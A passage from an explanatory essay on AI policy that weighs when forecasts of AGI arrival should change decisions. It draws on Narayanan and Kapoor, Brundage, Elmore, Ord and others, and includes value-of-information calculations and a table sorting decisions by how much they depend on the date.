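Narayanan and Kapoor would put many defenses where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't reliably tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can block fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. A hospital with offline backups is safer whether criminals attack it with AI in 2028 or without AI in 2040, so the case for spending on such defenses doesn't depend on a forecast.

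Other researchers recommend a similar policy but take the possibility of near-term AGI more seriously. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however its development unfolds. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

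The main objection is that resilience depends on AI spreading slowly. Society can learn from early, limited harms only if there is time before the worst ones. Hospitals and water companies adopt new defenses slowly because they have to test new systems, train staff and settle who is liable, the same reasons Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in general to spread slowly. Attackers can skip much of this work. If criminals start using a new capability within two months and hospitals need two years to defend against it, slow adoption leaves the hospitals exposed for 22 months.

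Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers face practical obstacles too, and that a capability shown in a test often doesn't work against a real target. That reply is stronger for biological weapons, which require materials and laboratory skill, than for cyberattacks, which AI agents can carry out entirely on computers. Backups and better filters are still worth having if AI spreads quickly, but a government that expects this also needs to test models before release and be able to delay a dangerous one.

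## When a better forecast would change the decision

A hospital can buy offline backups without waiting for a better forecast. Delaying a dangerous model costs much more, so a government might well want to know more about timing first. Decision theorists can calculate how useful that knowledge would be. Its "value of information" is the average result of deciding after learning it, minus the average result of deciding without it.

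### What the answer is worth

The measure that costs 8 prevents a loss of 20 if AGI arrives within five years. At a 30% chance of early arrival, it prevents a loss of 6 on average, which is less than it costs, so a planner should turn it down. A planner who knew in advance whether AGI would arrive early would buy the measure only if it would, and would then gain 20 − 8 = 12. There is a 30% chance of this, so the knowledge is worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, almost half the price of the measure.

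If the measure costs only 1, the planner should buy it anyway. Knowing the answer would save that 1 in the 70% of cases where AGI comes later, so it is worth only 0.7. The same calculation at other probabilities gives:

| Chance of early arrival | Value of knowing, if the measure costs 1 | Value of knowing, if it costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.6 |

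Each column peaks at the break-even probability, where the planner has the most to lose by guessing wrong.

Real research, though, only moves the probability rather than revealing the answer. Suppose a year of work on forecasting would move the planner's estimate from 30% to either 50% or 10%, with equal chances. At 50% the expensive measure gains 2, and at 10% the planner turns it down, so the research is worth 1. For the cheap measure the research is worth nothing, because the planner would buy it at 10%, 30% or 50%. If the research could only move the estimate to 25% or 35%, it would be worth nothing for the expensive measure either, since both are below 40%.

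The answer also has to come in time. Suppose waiting for it makes either measure too late in half the cases where AGI comes early. Waiting still gains 1.8 on the expensive measure, which is better than refusing it outright, but it gains only 2.85 on the cheap one, compared with 5 for buying immediately. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

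### The case that timelines are overrated

An accurate forecast can still be of little help. Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, gave an example from his work on AI policy at OpenAI. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, and it did. Knowing this in advance didn't help them prepare very much, because people still had to study each new system's abilities and risks, some of which nobody could have anticipated, and then coordinate with other organisations.

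He also thought that timeline research had already achieved most of its purpose by showing that experts considered AGI this century plausible, and that slightly better surveys wouldn't persuade the people who still doubted it. He thought the right actions were mostly the same whatever the timeline, apart from extremes such as one year versus 100: assessing risks more rigorously, doing basic safety research, and getting serious regulation started.

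Brundage's example is good evidence that knowing roughly when a capability will arrive doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. But it covers only two years, and much less was at stake than with AGI. His exception for extremes also matters more than it seems to, because the extremes he set aside are close to the two ends of Ord's careful forecast, which gives an 80% interval for transformative AI of 3 to 100 years.

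Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people have known for years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, and that this is enough to justify campaigning for a pause in frontier AI development. She considers a plan too fragile to be worth pursuing if it has to change with every new forecast. She has also seen people give up projects that might do the most good in 2029 for quicker and worse ones, as though nothing after the median forecast date counted.

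Suppose a project does 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028, 3 in 2029 and 4 in 2030, but only while AGI hasn't arrived. If the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived is 80%, 60%, 50% and 40% in those years, the project does 5.1 units of good on average. Under the same conditions, a quick project that does 2 units in each of the first two years and then ends does only 2.8 on average.

Elmore's argument is less convincing for the pause itself. Campaigning has few downsides, but a long pause would delay the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has much less reason to accept a pause in 2027 than someone who expects AGI in 2028. Elmore doesn't need a better forecast because she is already convinced the danger is close, which is a belief about timing.

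### Who decides, who leads and what can finish

One critic of Elmore's argument listed decisions that a narrower forecast would improve. If the crucial choices about AI come before January 2029, the current US administration will make them, and campaigners should plan around its officials. Several of philanthropists' reasons for saving their money become much weaker if those choices are only a few years away. A student has to weigh the benefits of a doctorate against the risk of being unavailable when the choices are made. Technical safety research on today's models is worth more if the first transformative systems resemble them.

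A commenter on Brundage's post pointed to projects that could use billions of dollars a year, such as funding a preferred AI laboratory. If AGI within ten years becomes twice as likely, a donor can justify spending twice as much on something that helps only if AGI arrives by then. Brundage replied that if he rewrote the post, he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample.

In October 2024 Miles Brundage changed his mind about forecasting more generally. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he still thought many policies didn't depend much on the exact date. But he had concluded that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. He compared this to the many warnings about pandemics before COVID.

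Forecasts can also persuade officials to act. The calculations above leave out this use because they assume that planners buy every measure worth its cost. If an official is neglecting even the cheap measure, evidence that persuades the official to buy it is worth the full gain of 5, rather than 0.7. The evidence doesn't need to be precise, since the official only has to believe that the chance is above 5%. Brundage worried, however, that policymakers might respond slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

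### Ord's broad timelines

Ord agrees that timing matters, but doubts that anyone can narrow it down much. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that a confident forecaster must believe that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see things more clearly. Many of those people are themselves unsure. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord's own median forecast is 2038, for AI that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned.

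Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast put the chance of AGI arriving at 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms combined. By that forecast, a campaigner who planned only for the most likely term had a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord concludes that people shouldn't compromise their values to please whoever now runs the government or the leading AI companies, because others may well be in charge when it matters.

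Whether a project makes sense can depend on whether AGI arrives early or late in the forecast range. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away.

#### Hedging and slow projects

Ord wants governments and universities to prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. In March, he thought that people already working on AI risk were doing this, and might even be betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it.

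The slow projects Ord has in mind include founding research fields, training students and writing books. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, a charity that Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage giving, has more than 10,000 members. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but not how often they fail, and both began when forecasters expected AGI to be much further away.

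According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the same interview, Ord now accepts that a five-year project might lose 20% to 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first. He would still choose it if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Few people have an option that much better than their next best, but someone with a rare chance to found an institution might.

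Ord's solution is for people to specialise. Each person can work toward one range of dates, provided that somebody is covering each of the others. To see how a group might divide itself, suppose that every doubling of the people working on a problem does the same additional amount of good. The best split is then in proportion to each period's probability multiplied by its importance. For a group of ten:

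| Chance of early arrival | People working on it, if both periods matter equally | People working on it, if early arrival matters four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 8 | 9 |

The forecast changes the split a lot, but even at 80% someone should still work on later arrival. In a comment on the Forethought essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AGI comes later, but work aimed at later arrival is less useful if AGI comes early. If he is right, the group should put more of its effort into early arrival than the table suggests.

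### Whether the evidence from late 2026 narrows the range

Kokotajlo has since abandoned the forecast that Ord used as his main example. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, now give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tom Davidson, writing in the newsletter that published Ord's essay, was also surprised by METR's findings at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls them a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner and a moderate reason to think that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

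Ord repeated his median of 2038 in July, four months before METR's report, and several of his reasons still hold. Most work lacks the automatic checks that helped AI improve at mathematics and programming. An AI learning to run a profitable café, for example, might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised when models fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November tests. Kinniment and colleagues, who ran those tests, warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is a reason to keep a wide range of dates in forecasts.

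The two forecasts also concern different milestones. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. It might need six months to 20 years of experience to perform at a senior level, depending on the work. So AI could excel at nearly every mental task in a test some years before it transforms the economy.

Suppose someone ignores that difference and gives both forecasts equal weight. If Lifland and colleagues give a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 and Ord would give about 6%, their average is 28%. But Ord puts half of his probability after 2038, so the averaged forecast puts at least 25% there. The new evidence makes early arrival much more likely, but the range of likely dates is still wide.

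A higher chance of early arrival weakens Ord's suspicion that people who work on AI risk focus too much on that possibility. If arrival before 2028 matters four times as much as later arrival, then raising its probability from 6% to 28% raises the share of people who should work on it from two in ten to six in ten. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Few single projects could pass both tests, but a group of people working on different projects could.

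### The costs of preparing too late and too early

Many people argue that planners should assume AGI is near, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready. If it arrives in 2050, they say, governments that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing laboratories and experts that are useful anyway. Ord points out that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

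Stakes this high can justify almost any measure, provided it works. If the loss were 20,000 instead of 20, the measure costing 8 would be worth taking at any probability above 0.04%, and no plausible forecast would change the decision. But a hasty rule might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by blocking defensive uses of AI. If there is a 55% chance that the rule prevents a given amount of harm and a 45% chance that it causes the same amount, its average benefit is only a tenth of that amount. Raising the stakes increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so it can't make up for not knowing which the rule will produce.

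Acting too early also uses money and staff that could have gone to present problems. Sarma and colleagues note that these losses are easy to overlook because they are spread out and appear late, whereas a failure to prepare is easy to see and to blame on someone.

Warnings can also reduce a forecaster's credibility. Ord expects some people to dismiss the forecasters behind *AI 2027* if that year passes quietly, because many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction. Suppose a warning that AGI is imminent has a 60% chance of getting a government to act, which would prevent a loss of 20 units. If AGI comes later, the government trusts the next warning less, and its chance of acting on it falls from 60% to 20%. At a 30% chance of early arrival, the first warning has an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.6 and an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.4 × 20 = 5.6. With these numbers, the warning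 is worth giving only if the chance of early arrival is above 40%. A forecaster who openly says "30%" may persuade fewer people now but would lose less credibility if AGI comes late.

The argument for erring on the early side therefore works best for measures that a government can reverse. Brundage cites David Collingridge, who observed that regulators tend to act either too early, when they know too little, or too late, when a technology is hard to change. Collingridge recommended steps that regulators could reverse or correct as they learned more.

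Forecasters could help more by estimating the effects of particular choices. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn very little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a treaty or a new investment would change that chance. They recommend asking how the expected dates would shift under each policy.

### Which decisions depend on the date

Timing matters most for decisions that are expensive, hard to reverse, or useful only if AGI arrives in a particular period.

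| Sensitivity to the date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Building the ability to test AI models | It is cheap compared with the losses it could prevent, and governments need it for today's models too |
| Low | Measuring and publishing AI progress | Planners need the measurements to know when to change course, whatever date they expect |
| Low | Keeping research funding steady | Research programs take years to mature and lose people if budgets follow each new forecast |
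| Moderate | Writing a book, founding a field or starting a doctorate | AGI may arrive first, but a project several times better than the alternatives can still be the best choice |
| Moderate | Choosing a problem in alignment research | Work on today's models is worth most if AGI is near, while a later date leaves time for new approaches |
| Moderate | Preparing for job losses | Payments can wait until losses appear, but governments need years to set up the programs |
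| High | Building a European alternative to American AI | It could hardly succeed within two years but might be vital within ten |
| High | Choosing which politicians to win over | The people now in office may be gone before the crucial decisions |
| High | Restricting chip exports to China | The restrictions help the United States if AGI is near but may strengthen China's chip industry by the mid-2030s |
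| High | Deciding when to spend a philanthropic fund | Money still in the bank when AGI arrives may come too late, but a fund that spends everything now has nothing left if AGI takes decades |
| High | Pausing frontier AI development for years | The pause delays benefits from the start, while the danger it prevents may be close or decades away |
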